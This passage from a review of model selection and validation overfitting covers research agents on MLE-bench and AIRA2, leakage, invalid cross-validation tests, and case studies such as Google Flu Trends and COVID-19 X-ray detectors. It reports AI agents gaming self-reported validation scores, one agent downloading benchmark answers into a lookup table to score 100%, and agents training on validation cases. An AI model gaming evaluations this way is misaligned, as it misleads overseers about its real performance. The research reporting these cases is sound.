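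These rankings also compare averages over 30 runs, whereas the lender runs its search once and has to pick one setting. The setting with the best validation score differed from the one with the best test score in about half of the CIFAR-10 runs and nearly nine out of ten MRPC runs. So there may be good reasons to prefer one architecture even though the choice of settings within it is largely chance.

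Random search is also a mild test because it doesn't use earlier scores to choose the next settings. Fregonara and colleagues tried a longer search, with 100 settings, on only one network, and they didn't study boosted trees or other models for tabular data. Inflation could also be larger when many groups reuse one test set for years.

### Research agents on MLE-bench

AI agents can run a search for days, and they often write the code that scores their own candidates. The evidence on how well those scores hold up when re-tested comes mainly from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which is built from past Kaggle competitions. Kaggle does not release its held-out data, so MLE-bench splits each competition's public training data into new training and test sets. An agent earns a medal if its test score would have placed high enough on the original leaderboard.

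Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran several search strategies for 24 hours per task on 22 of the less complex competitions. Each agent scored its candidates by five-fold cross-validation and submitted the highest scorer. For AIDE, the agent that keeps editing its best program so far, the medal rate suggested by the validation scores rose throughout the day, while the actual medal rate levelled off and fell slightly.

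To find out where the loss came from, Toledo and colleagues let the test score replace the validation score at one or both stages.

| Score that guides the search | Score that picks the submission | Gain in medal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validation | Validation | (standard practice) |
| Validation | Test | 9 to 13 points |
| Test | Test | 9 to 17 points |

Changing only the final pick closed the whole gap for the two strategies that explored most widely, and more than 60% of it for the two greedy strategies. The agents had often found a better model but not submitted it. When Toledo and colleagues took the three candidates with the best validation scores and counted whichever did best on the test, the medal rate rose by about 10 points.

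The gain of 9 to 13 points probably overstates what a better selection rule could achieve. The highest of many test scores is partly luck too, so some of the extra medals would disappear on fresh data. A medal rate also exaggerates small differences, because a tiny change in score can move a submission across the medal threshold. Brilliantov and colleagues later measured losses in leaderboard position of only a few percentile points.

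Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, name two causes of the gap. Agents report their own validation scores and can game them. They also use the same validation data to guide the search and to pick the winner, which makes overfitting more likely as the search gets longer. In some runs, a bug in an agent's scoring code also produced perfect validation scores on any split of the data, which ruined the rest of the search.

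Their new system, AIRA2, changes how the scoring works:

1. Before the search, the researchers split the labeled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice.
2. The agents see only the labels of the training part.
3. A separate program scores every candidate on the second part and returns nothing but the score.
4. After the search, the program picks the winner by its score on the third part, which has had no influence on the search.

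Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit these changes with a gain of 13.0 percentile points in average leaderboard position after 24 hours and 18.4 points after 72 hours. The averages in their results table give slightly larger gains, 15.0 and 19.7 points. Between 24 and 72 hours, the average position rose from the 71.8 to the 76.0 percentile with the changes but stayed at about the 56th percentile without them.

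They then checked whether the search had overfitted the data that guided it, the second of their two causes. If it had, picking the winner on those data should have worked noticeably worse than picking it on the untouched 10%. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising either way. They conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy scoring, such as splits that changed from one candidate to the next and let weak candidates win by luck. These results are good evidence against overfitting as the main cause in searches of this length. But the new system removed self-reported scores and changing splits together, so the comparison can't separate the effects of gaming and noise.

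Some MLE-bench test results are too high for a different reason. In several tasks, the files that agents receive reveal the answers. One task is to predict which requests for a free pizza on an online forum succeeded, and the data include the username of the person who gave the pizza. The top entry on the early 2026 leaderboard had a medal rate of 77.8% and was marked for known leakage. *Pro² Agent* (2026) leaves out entries that used feedback from the test set, and reports 57 medals in 75 competitions, or 76.0%, for a new agent after 48 hours.

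### Winners that fit in a short description

Bertran and colleagues offer a more general explanation for why long searches overfit so little. A search may involve hundreds of scores, but the winning strategy usually consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a batch size, so a competent colleague could rebuild the model from a short note.

This limits overfitting because there are relatively few short notes. The standard bound for k candidates fixed in advance applies to any list someone could have written down before seeing the validation data. All possible messages up to a given length form such a list, even if an adaptive search decides which message to send, so k is the number of possible messages. Suppose a message has at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000. With 95% confidence, the margin is about 6 points for 50,000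 validation cases and about 20 for 5,000, which is too wide to be useful. Bertran and colleagues accept that the bound is loose, since it counts every string of 32 tokens, including nonsense, and they rely mainly on experiments.

The researchers used agents built on Claude, a language model, and eight datasets that ranged from census tables to photographs and text. An "explorer" agent searched for good models and received a validation score for each. Another agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a message of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then built its own model from only this message and the training data. The researchers repeated this each time the explorer found a new best model. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model's validation result was at most 5% worse than the explorer's. With an empty message, the fresh agent only matched the explorer's first attempt.

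In one search, the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices in training a small language model. A 16-token message was enough for a fresh agent to match its performance, but performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens, which left no room for the batch size and two other settings. Most of the 30 choices either mattered little or would have been made by a fresh agent anyway, so an explanation of the selection can concentrate on the few that had to be in the message. However, the message leaves out the rejected alternatives and the evidence against them.

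A second experiment restricted the explorer's feedback with a stricter version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which reveals only whether a new model beats the best so far. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories up to the last improvement, which gives a bound of 4.7 points for 5,000 validation cases. Explorers with this one-bit feedback did as well as explorers with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. On the five classification tasks, validation accuracy differed from accuracy on fresh data by at most 1.9 points.

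Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their explanation fail by giving explorers direct access to the validation cases and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. The explorers trained on those cases, among other things. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Fresh agents with 128-token messages failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, as the explanation predicts. They also failed on 6 of the other 64, which would be false alarms if someone used the method to detect overfitting.

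The overfitting in that test was blatant, and a tolerance of 5% is much wider than the gap between the lender's top two candidates, so the method may miss a winner whose score is a fraction of a point higher by luck. The bound also applies only to the rebuilt model, not to the explorer's original. If the language model had learned some of the public validation data in training, the length of the message would understate the information the agents had, although the poor results with very short messages are some evidence against this.

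### Why the results differ

The findings range from almost no distortion to a severe one. They are in different units, so the table only allows a rough comparison.

| Search | Who computes the score | Distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 random settings (Fregonara and colleagues) | The researchers | 0.1 to 1.6 points of accuracy |
| Up to 50 adaptive submissions with one-bit feedback (Bertran and colleagues) | A separate program | 0.0 to 1.9 points of accuracy |
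| 72 hours in AIRA2 (Hambardzumyan and colleagues) | A separate program | Under 4 percentile points below the best available pick |
| 24 hours on MLE-bench (Toledo and colleagues) | The agent | 9 to 13 points of medal rate |
| Agents with access to the validation cases (Bertran and colleagues) | A separate program, on cases the agent can train on | Over 10% at more than a third of checkpoints |

Some of the spread comes from the amount of held-out data. Fregonara and colleagues found inflation of around a tenth of a point on CIFAR-10, where they had 60,000 images to divide up, and around ten times as much on MRPC, where they had about 4,000 sentence pairs. The famous benchmarks that held up well have large test sets, so their results are a poor guide for a hospital with 300 patients.

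The length of the search seems to matter less than worst-case theory suggests. AIRA2 was still improving on the hidden test data after 72 hours, and *Pro² Agent* earned more medals when its time limit rose to 48 hours. In the runs where Toledo and colleagues saw performance stall, the agents were also scoring themselves on changing splits. But these searches are short compared with years of work on one dataset, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing time.

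Control over the metric appears to affect the distortion most. The distortion was small, even in long adaptive searches, when a separate program computed the score on fixed cases that the agent couldn't see, but large when agents scored themselves or could train on the validation cases. No study has varied the three factors separately on the same tasks, so this ranking is tentative. The results suggest that the lender could take the simple precaution of keeping the validation labels away from any person or program that proposes candidates.

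### What a model relies on

A high test score can come from something other than skill at the task. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 recent research problems, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. They then read all the code and found that only six of the 11 were clean. On a set of questions about financial reports, an agent had downloaded the answers, built a lookup table from them, and used a language model only for questions missing from the table. It scored 100%, against a previous best of 78%.

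New questions would have exposed the lookup table, but a re-test can't expose a shortcut that works just as well in the new data. If doctors also drew ink around the suspicious lesions in new photographs from the same clinics, a classifier that relies on the ink will keep its score. Recht and colleagues tried hard to make their new images resemble the old ones, so any shortcut that worked in the old images probably worked in theirs too. Re-tests of this kind also couldn't distinguish between the ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues told apart with stress tests, or between the lender's stated-income and bank-income models.

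## Reviews and surveys: what is recorded of the selection

An auditor can re-test a model if she has the model and some new data. To find out why an organisation chose it over the other candidates, she also needs a selection record that lists the models considered, their scores and the reasons for each choice. Most evidence about such records comes from reviews of published research, because few outsiders can read a company's notes.

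### How a search becomes hard to reconstruct

Suppose the lender's analyst has left, and an auditor tries to repeat the search that picked the boosted trees. The analyst saved only the winning model, so the scores of the other 719 candidates are gone. If the auditor knows the grid, she can train them all again. But the analyst may also have tried a neural network, got a poor score and overwritten the code, leaving no trace of that candidate in the surviving files.

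Some choices left no software log because they did not involve training a model. For example, the analyst might have plotted the default rate against the age of the bank account, seen no pattern and left that feature out. This used the outcome to choose features, just as a correlation screen does. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, note that competition organisers keep the evaluation data away from participants, but in most scientific uses of machine learning the researcher has the whole dataset while building the model.

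Even a complete list of candidates would not show how each one led to the next. If the auditor reruns the lender's first grid and gets slightly different scores, different settings may score best, and she would then place the second grid around those.

A rerun is likely to give slightly different scores if the analyst did not save the random seeds, or if a newer version of the software has different default settings. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a reporting standard for research that uses machine learning, describes how hard exact repetition is even when the original researchers help. Two editors of a journal issue spent 13 months and exchanged dozens of emails trying to rerun the code behind 12 papers, and could verify only seven. Even installing the right version of every software package was difficult. Another researcher tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers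 from their text alone, and failed with 93 of them. Most of the attempts succeeded, but reproducing a selected model's result is easier than reproducing the search that led to its selection.

The analyst may also never have stated some of the reasons, even privately. Tavares, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Variability-Aware Machine Learning Model Selection*, describe model selection as ad hoc, informal and dependent on many tacit factors. They say this to motivate their own design method, and don't count how many teams work this way. The method maps facts such as the sample size and the type of prediction to suitable algorithms. This mapping would document why the lender considered boosted trees, but not why one set of boosted trees beat another.

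Saving the score table and the software versions would solve part of the problem with little effort. Informal looks at the data and unstated reasons are harder to recover, because someone has to write them down during the search.

### What biomedical papers report about the winner's lead

Even a short record should show whether the winning model's lead was larger than the noise in the scores. In a May 2026 preprint, *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues checked this in studies that used cross-validation to compare models. They took papers published between June 2020 and June 2025 in journals with an impact factor of at least 15, which usually have the strictest reporting rules.

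| Stage of the review | Studies left |
| --- | --- |
| Found by the search | 2,400 |
| Compared the performance of models | 1,875 |
| Clearly applied a statistical test or gave a confidence interval | 867 |
| Used results from the folds, in a procedure clear enough to assess | 265 |
| Applied a test that the reviewers could assess for fold dependence | 210 |
| Used a test that allows for dependence between folds | 6 |

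The largest drop is at the third row, where 1,008 of the 1,875 studies (54%) did not clearly apply a test or report a confidence interval. Some only compared two scores, and others were too vague for the reviewers to tell whether they had done either. A reader of these papers can't know whether the better model was ahead by more than chance would explain. The next drop, of 602 studies, is harder to interpret because it combines unclear procedures with tests that did not use fold-level results, and those tests may have been well described.

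Of the remaining 210 studies, 204 (97%) used a test that treats the folds as independent, most often a paired t-test or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

### Why the folds are not independent

Suppose the lender compares boosted trees with logistic regression by ten-fold cross-validation and gets ten differences in score, one per fold. A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, estimated from the spread of the ten differences.

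But any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine folds, and each fold is used once for testing and nine times for training. If the trees happen to do better on these 10,000 loans, they will tend to do better in all ten folds. The differences then rise and fall together, and their spread is too small to show how much the average would change with a new sample of loans.

If each difference has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, then for K differences

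variance of the average, as the t-test estimates it = σ²(1 − ρ) / K

true variance of the average = σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

With K = 10 and a correlation of only 0.13, the true variance is about 2.5 times the estimate. If the differences are normally distributed, a test that should have a 5% false positive rate then has a rate of about 19%.

Zeng and colleagues found the same average rate in simulations. They needed pairs of models that were different but equally good, and made them like this:

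1. Draw a sample from a large dataset and make two copies.
2. In each copy, shuffle the labels of the same share of cases, choosing the cases independently.
3. Train the same algorithm on both copies, with the same folds.
4. Test whether the two sets of scores differ significantly.

Since both copies contain the same amount of noise, any significant difference is a false positive. The comparison covered 420 scenarios, which used data on handwritten digits, brain scans, forests and metabolic pathways and varied in sample size, noise level and tuning method. The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test both gave false positives about 19% of the time on average. The rate was clearly above 5% in about 64% of the scenarios.

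Repeating the ten-fold cross-validation 30 times with fresh shuffles raised the average false-positive rate to 77%, and with more repeats it approached 100%. The formulas give the same result for 30 repeats, which produce 300 differences. If each pair of differences has a correlation of 0.13, the true variance is about 46 times the estimate, and the false-positive rate is again 77%. As K grows, the t-test's estimate of the variance shrinks towards zero, but the true variance never falls below ρσ².

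Two equally good models will almost always differ slightly on any given sample of 10,000 loans. Repeating the cross-validation measures that small difference more and more precisely, so it eventually becomes statistically significant. But the repeats add no new borrowers, so they can't show which model would do better on another sample.

Repetition is still a good way to stabilize a score, and Zeng and colleagues defend it. But it is a mistake to enter all 300 differences into a test that assumes they are independent.

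Some studies enter each case separately, so 1,000 cases give 1,000 pairs of results instead of ten. On the metabolic data, this raised the false-positive rate for a single run from 24% to 38%.

Correcting the test is difficult because a single cross-validation gives two usable numbers, the average and the spread of the differences, while the calculation has three unknowns: the true average, the variance and the correlation. The corrected resampled t-test, which four of the six sound studies used, avoids this problem by assuming that the correlation equals the share of cases in each test fold, or 0.1 for ten folds. In one set of simulations, this assumed correlation was often too low. The test gave significantly too many false positives in 44% of the ten-fold scenarios in that set, but it performed well in another set.

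Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP, which estimates the correlation from the data. It splits the cases at random into two halves, runs a separate cross-validation in each half, and repeats this with new splits. The two halves share no cases, so their results are independent, and the differences between them reveal the true variance. SHARP kept false positives near 5% and detected real differences about 28 percentage points more often than the 5×2 t-test, an older valid method. However, each model trains on half the data or less, which could change the ranking if one model benefits more from extra cases. Zeng and colleagues recommend the corrected t-test as a reasonable alternative for small samples.

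The 97% of studies with an invalid test did not necessarily reach wrong conclusions, because a large difference between models would often stay significant under a better test. Zeng and colleagues say they have made this mistake in their own earlier work. They attribute it to a gap in training rather than carelessness, partly because the share of invalid tests was no lower in journals with stricter policies or in studies that shared data or code. They could hardly have detected a lower share with only six valid studies to compare. But their explanation is plausible, since rerunning the shared code gives the same invalid p-value.

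Even a valid test has another limit in explaining the lender's choice, because it is meant to compare two models that the analyst fixed in advance. If the lender tests the best of 720 candidates against its old scorecard on the folds used to select it, that candidate's score already includes selection bias, so the test will still favour it too often.

Zeng and colleagues ask researchers to report the number of folds, the number of repetitions, exactly which test they used, and how they combined the results from the folds before testing them. The last item would show whether an analyst who ran five-fold cross-validation 100 times gave the test 100 numbers or 500.

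### When the reported reason is wrong

A large reported lead can also come from leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, covering 648 affected papers.

These totals don't show what share of papers are faulty, because the reviews were not a random sample and some reported only the faulty papers. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound. Some reviews do give the number of papers examined. In clinical epidemiology, 48 of 71 papers selected features using the training and test data together, and in genomics 23 of 41 did. The same error let Baygin and colleagues' constructed model "predict" random labels with 93% accuracy.

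Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, in three groups:

- **The training and test data are not properly separate.** The researchers have no test set, fill in missing values or rebalance the classes before splitting the data, select features on all the data, or leave duplicates on both sides of the split.
- **A feature gives away the outcome.** One study predicted high blood pressure using a feature that recorded whether the patient took drugs for it.
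- **The test data don't match the claim.** They come from before the training data, from the same people as the training data, or from an unrepresentative sample.

Most of the reviews looked only at the papers, not the code, so they could miss errors that the text didn't mention. Four papers in leading political science journals, for example, had claimed that complex models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression. When Kapoor and Narayanan went through the code and data, they found leakage in all four. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. After correction, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

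According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. Each paper clearly gave higher accuracy as the reason for preferring the complex model, and the reason was wrong. A selection record therefore needs enough code and data for someone else to check the stated reasons.

### What a reporting standard asks for

Kapoor and colleagues drew up REFORMS to prevent errors like these. Nineteen researchers from computer science, the social sciences, biomedicine and other fields agreed on 32 items. The table paraphrases the items most relevant to selection and shows how the lender might answer them.

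| Item | What to report | A possible answer from the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5a | A description of all the models trained | 720 candidates of three types |
| 5b | Why these types of model | They usually do well on data in tables |
| 5d | How the final model was selected | Highest average AUC over five folds |
| 5e | Details of the hyperparameter tuning | A grid of 20 settings for each type |
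| 5f | Why the baselines are appropriate | The logistic regression had as many settings as the trees |
| 7a | Why the metric suits the task | The lender uses the model to rank applicants by risk |

In other items, researchers are asked to justify that no test data influenced the preparation or modeling steps, and to give the uncertainty of each score. Honest answers would therefore reveal many of the problems described in the reviews.

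But the lender could give every answer in the table and still omit the regression's score of 0.779, or the order in which the analyst tried things. Taken literally, item 5a also covers abandoned candidates, but a reader cannot tell if a grid is missing. The guidance for item 5d mentions that equally accurate models can make different predictions for the same people, but leaves the researchers to decide what to say about that.

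The lender's model also falls outside the intended scope of REFORMS, which is for scientific claims. Kapoor and colleagues exclude routine business prediction, partly because a company can see whether its predictions come true. They consider this a better test of whether an application works than a checklist. Checking predictions against outcomes is a good test of accuracy, though a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. But this test doesn't show why the lender preferred one accurate model to another.

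Checklists seem to improve what researchers provide. Kapoor and colleagues cite NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with code and data. The next year the conference introduced a checklist that recommended both, and the share rose to over 75%, although other things may also have changed that year. Promises to provide material later are much less reliable. Researchers requested the data behind 1,792 papers in open-access biomedical journals that listed it as available on request, and did not receive it for 1,669 of them.

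### How people choose when the scores don't decide

A model's score often can't be the only reason for choosing it, although the lender's answer to item 5d, "highest average AUC", implies that it was. *Visualizing the Implicit Model Selection Tradeoff* (He and Shaposhnik, 2023) compared 15 types of model on each of four datasets and found that the best ones had similar cross-validated accuracy. On credit data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, five very different models tied for the highest test accuracy, at 74%. Two of them, a logistic regression and a neural network, agreed on 98% of the test cases, so choosing between those two would affect relatively few applicants, but it would still require a reason other than accuracy.

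Chen and Cummings (2023), in *Subjectivity in Unsupervised Machine Learning Model Selection*, asked 33 people to choose among hidden Markov models and explain their choices. Twenty-seven were students in computer science or related fields, and six were professionals. Hidden Markov models account for a sequence of visible events with a smaller number of unseen states. The events were players' actions in a computer game, although the participants did not know this. The number of states is a hyperparameter, and the candidate models had between 2 and 20.

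Each participant saw three scenarios, with small, medium and large datasets. They saw which candidate scored best on each of seven information criteria, including AIC and BIC. They also saw which candidate had the best average in cross-validation, which was the most consistent across folds, and which had the best result on its worst fold.

The criteria can easily point in opposite directions. On the smallest dataset, the penalty for each parameter was 2 points under AIC and about 8.5 under BIC:

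| Candidate | AIC (lower is better) | BIC (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 states | 17,413 | 17,674 |
| 9 states | 16,963 | 18,551 |

In the medium scenario, the same candidate was the most consistent and had the best worst-fold score, and 31 of the 33 participants chose it. In the other two scenarios, different candidates scored best on different cross-validation measures, and participants were divided in their choices. On the smallest dataset, 13 chose the model with two states, and one of them said they often prefer simplicity to accuracy. Another participant rejected that model because two was the smallest possible number of states.

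Participants rated the importance of four considerations in each scenario, and Chen and Cummings classed 13 of the 33 (39%) as inconsistent because their ranking of these considerations changed so much between scenarios. Only two of those 13 attributed the change to the size of the dataset. Participants with more machine learning experience were not more consistent, but only ten had over three years of it.

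This is weak evidence about a lender's modeling team. The sample was small and mostly students, and nobody would have to defend their choice to a customer or a regulator. Ten participants said they would have liked to know the context, which a lender's team would have. The models had no outcome to predict, so participants had nothing like a default rate to guide their choice. Still, all the participants had the same complete table of scores. Two people could pick the same model for different reasons, and sharing a reason didn't mean they would pick the same model. An auditor with only the table couldn't have worked out their reasons.

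Chen and Cummings recommend that researchers report how much they value simplicity and justify it for the application. The lender could do this before the search by deciding, for example, to use a logistic regression unless another model beats it by at least 0.005 in AUC. With scores of 0.779 and 0.781, that rule would have selected the regression, and the applicant who was refused would have been accepted.

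### Logs from software and agents

Automated searches seem to remove most of these difficulties, since software can log every candidate it tries. An AI agent's log can be much fuller than a grid search's table of scores, because it can include the text the language model received, the code it wrote and the results.

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) collected such logs from six research agents, each run three times on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, with 100 steps per run. All the agents used the same language model and the same software for editing and running code, so only their search strategies differed. The software logged the full prompt and code change for every edit, and the agents saw only validation scores during the search.

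From these 324 runs, Zou and colleagues calculated 12 measures of how each search proceeded. Four had a statistically significant correlation with the final improvement on the test set:

| Measure | Rank correlation with final improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the best validation improvement so far, over all steps | +0.78 |
| Step at which the agent first beat the starting program | −0.29 |
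| Number of directions in which the code effectively varied | −0.14 |
| Furthest distance of the code from the starting program | +0.12 |

Neither the number of distinct kinds of solution nor the amount of computing showed a significant correlation. The largest correlation holds partly by definition, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent that ends with a large improvement usually had some of it earlier. The two smallest explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in rank. The correlations also pool all 18 tasks, whose average improvements ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.9. On an easy task, an agent tends to improve early and by a lot, whatever its strategy.

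Researchers can use logs like these to learn which search habits go with good results. Explaining why one run ended with a particular program is a different problem, as Autoresearch, the simplest of the six agents, illustrates. It makes one change at a time, keeps the change only if the validation score improves, and otherwise restores the previous version. The exact cause of every step in its log is therefore whether the score went up.

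The log fully records the rule and its results, but it doesn't show how much of each improvement was noise. With a different random seed, the agent might have kept a change that it narrowly rejected, and every later change would then have started from a different program. Before the log began, the people who set up the task had also chosen the score, the starting program and the files that the agent could edit. If the lender ran such an agent, the log would likewise omit the lender's reasons for using AUC and for defining default as it does.

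Some agents also produce written reasons. In one of the six, The AI Scientist v2, a language model keeps a journal of the experiments and uses it to guide the search. These notes may help an auditor, who would have to check them against what the agent did. Chen and Cummings put their three scenarios to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Google Bard, three times each. Each model changed its choice in at least one scenario, even with an identical prompt. Those models are now several generations old and newer ones may be more consistent, but a fluent reason for one choice is not evidence that the same system would make that choice again.

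A complete log is most useful when an auditor also has the data and the code, because she can rerun the search with new shuffles and seeds. If the lender's boosted trees beat the regression in only 52 of 100 reruns, the analyst's choice between them depended mostly on luck. If they win 95 times, the choice was not due to the shuffle, but it could still be due to the particular sample of loans, since all 100 reruns use the same borrowers.

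## Case reports: Google Flu Trends, COVID-19 X-ray detectors and GPT-4o

Outsiders seldom get a complete log together with the data and the code. In three well-known cases, a model did well in validation but badly in use, and the people who had to work out why had different material each time. Google published its flu estimates every week but not the search terms behind them. Developers of COVID-19 X-ray detectors used public images, so anyone could repeat the training. OpenAI wrote its own account of how it chose a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

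People report failures far more often than successes, because a model that fails in public attracts investigators and hardly anyone writes up one that keeps working. We can use case reports to trace how a selection went wrong, but this bias means we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, used Google searches to estimate flu levels in the United States. Specifically, it estimated the percentage of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, an official figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC publishes that figure with a delay of one to two weeks, while Google's estimates took about a day.

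Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how Google chose the model. The search was correlation screening on a huge scale, and it used no prior knowledge about flu:

1. For each of the 50 million most common search queries, compute its share of all searches in each week and each of nine regions.
2. In each region, take 128 weeks of flu-season data and use 96 of them to fit a line that predicts the official figure from the query's share (both as log-odds).
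3. Measure the correlation between the line's predictions and the official figure in the other 32 weeks. Four folds in nine regions give 36 correlations per query.
4. Average the 36 correlations, after a standard transformation, and rank the queries.
5. Add together the searches for the top N queries, and choose the N that fits held-out data best.

Google fitted 450 million models this way, one for each query in each region. The best N was 45, so the final model used the combined volume of those 45 queries. It had an average correlation of 0.90 with the official figures over the fitting period. On 42 later weeks not used in the search, the correlation was 0.97.

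Google Flu Trends chose its 45 search queries from 50 million candidates. If all 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions) had been independent, the best of 50 million random series would have reached a correlation of only about 0.16 by luck. But the real points were far from independent. They covered just four winters, and any search that rose and fell with the flu season would do well in all four, and again in the fifth winter, which supplied most of the test data. Of the 55 queries ranked just below the chosen 45, 19 had nothing to do with flu. Some were about high school basketball, whose season overlaps with flu's.

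Ginsberg and colleagues describe an automatic cutoff that kept the top 45 queries because that number fitted held-out data best. Some critics have said instead that Google's engineers removed the basketball searches by hand. Ginsberg and colleagues had also chosen not to filter the 50 million queries in advance. One reason was that irrelevant queries at the top of the ranking would have been a sign that the method didn't work, but the top 45 all looked relevant.

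This was a weak check, because a query can be relevant to flu in an ordinary winter and much less so in another kind of outbreak. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a review by Google and CDC staff, give the main topics in the original model and in the one that replaced it in September 2009:

| Topic, with examples of queries | Share of search volume, original model | Share, updated model |
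| --- | --- | --- |
| Complications of flu and their symptoms ("pnumonia", "symptoms of bronchitis") | 48% | 17% |
| Symptoms of flu itself ("fever", "early signs of the flu") | 8% | 69% |
| Antibiotics and related diseases ("amoxicillin", "strep throat") | 28% | under 1% |
| Cold and flu remedies ("robitussin") | 12% | 4% |

The original model relied mostly on searches about illnesses that accompany flu in winter. In spring 2009 a new strain, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread out of season, and searches about bronchitis and pneumonia did not rise with it as they had with winter flu. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that Google's national estimate of the spring wave was about 3% of the official figure, measured in medical visits above the seasonal baseline.

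One of the model's own queries, "symptoms of flu", continued to track the official figures closely. Before the pandemic, "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had also tracked them closely, so the data available then gave little reason to prefer one of these queries to another, just as past loans gave the lender no reason to prefer stated income to bank income.

The updated model used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the original. Its national estimates were good for the rest of 2009 and in the following winter. In the winter of 2012–13 they peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, while the official peak was 6.1%. Over the whole season, the model estimated 2.7 times as many visits above the baseline as the official figure.

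Olson and colleagues also compared each model's fit before and after it went into use. For the original model, R² fell from 0.91 to 0.64 nationally and from 0.89 to 0.03 in New York. For the updated model, it fell from 0.94 to 0.73 nationally but rose in New York City.

Estimates can have a high R² and still be far off, because correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together. In 2012–13 the national R² was 0.90 although the estimates were far too high. Correlation also depends on which weeks are included. For the spring wave of 2009, Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29 for the original model, while Olson and colleagues report an R² of 0.91. Most of the difference probably arises because Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense media coverage. Google had ranked its 50 million candidates by correlation alone, but Olson and colleagues recommend also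 judging such a system by the start, peak and total size of each epidemic.

Outsiders found these errors by comparing Google's published estimates with official counts. Local health officials noticed the mismatch during the pandemic. Google later replaced its past estimates with ones recalculated by the updated model, but Olson and colleagues had a copy of the originals from 1 August 2009.

They did not have the search terms, which Google still had not disclosed in 2013. Google had published topics and a few sample queries, and its papers give slightly different counts of the queries in the original model (45 in one, about 40 in the other). A public Google tool for finding correlated searches did not return the published samples. Olson and colleagues say this secrecy makes it hard to identify the reasons for the errors.

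Google Flu Trends' overestimate in 2012–13 has at least two plausible explanations. Heavy news coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu, or Google may have created extra searches when it began suggesting related terms to users. Weekly counts for each query could help distinguish these explanations, since news coverage should raise many flu searches for a few weeks, while the suggestions should raise particular searches from the date they were introduced.

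In these years, a simple projection from CDC figures that were already three weeks old was more accurate than Google's estimates. Ginsberg and colleagues report no comparison with such a projection, so they had compared the 50 million candidate queries only with each other. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review of new tools for tracking outbreaks.

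### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained neural networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy on held-out images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the networks were using something other than the disease. They trained new networks in the same way rather than testing the published ones, starting from a standard network already trained to classify ordinary photographs. They trained each network for 30 passes through the X-rays and kept the version from the pass with the highest validation AUC, so each training run was a small search among 30 candidate models.

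They assembled two datasets, with these numbers of X-rays before they removed unsuitable ones:

| | With COVID-19 | Without COVID-19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset I, like those in the published work | 408, from journal figures and websites | 112,120, from one American hospital |
| Dataset II, meant to be cleaner | 1,596, from several hospitals around Valencia, Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

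In Dataset I, the source of an image reveals its diagnosis. A network that learned only to tell the two sources apart would have a perfect AUC of 1 on held-out images. DeGrave and colleagues kept each patient's X-rays in a single fold, but neither this nor repeated or nested cross-validation would prevent the problem, because the source matches the diagnosis in every fold. They call this worst-case confounding. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where he worked, that such confounding lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

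The networks trained on Dataset I did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. DeGrave and colleagues had expected networks trained on Dataset II to generalize better, since all of its images came from one region. But those networks also did well on images from their own dataset and badly on Dataset I.

Performance can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than reliance on shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, also showed a gap, so the networks' complexity did not explain it. They also checked whether the journal images showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, many of which came from patients diagnosed by a laboratory test. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

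To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers first made saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that scores each pixel. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added to the images, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders.

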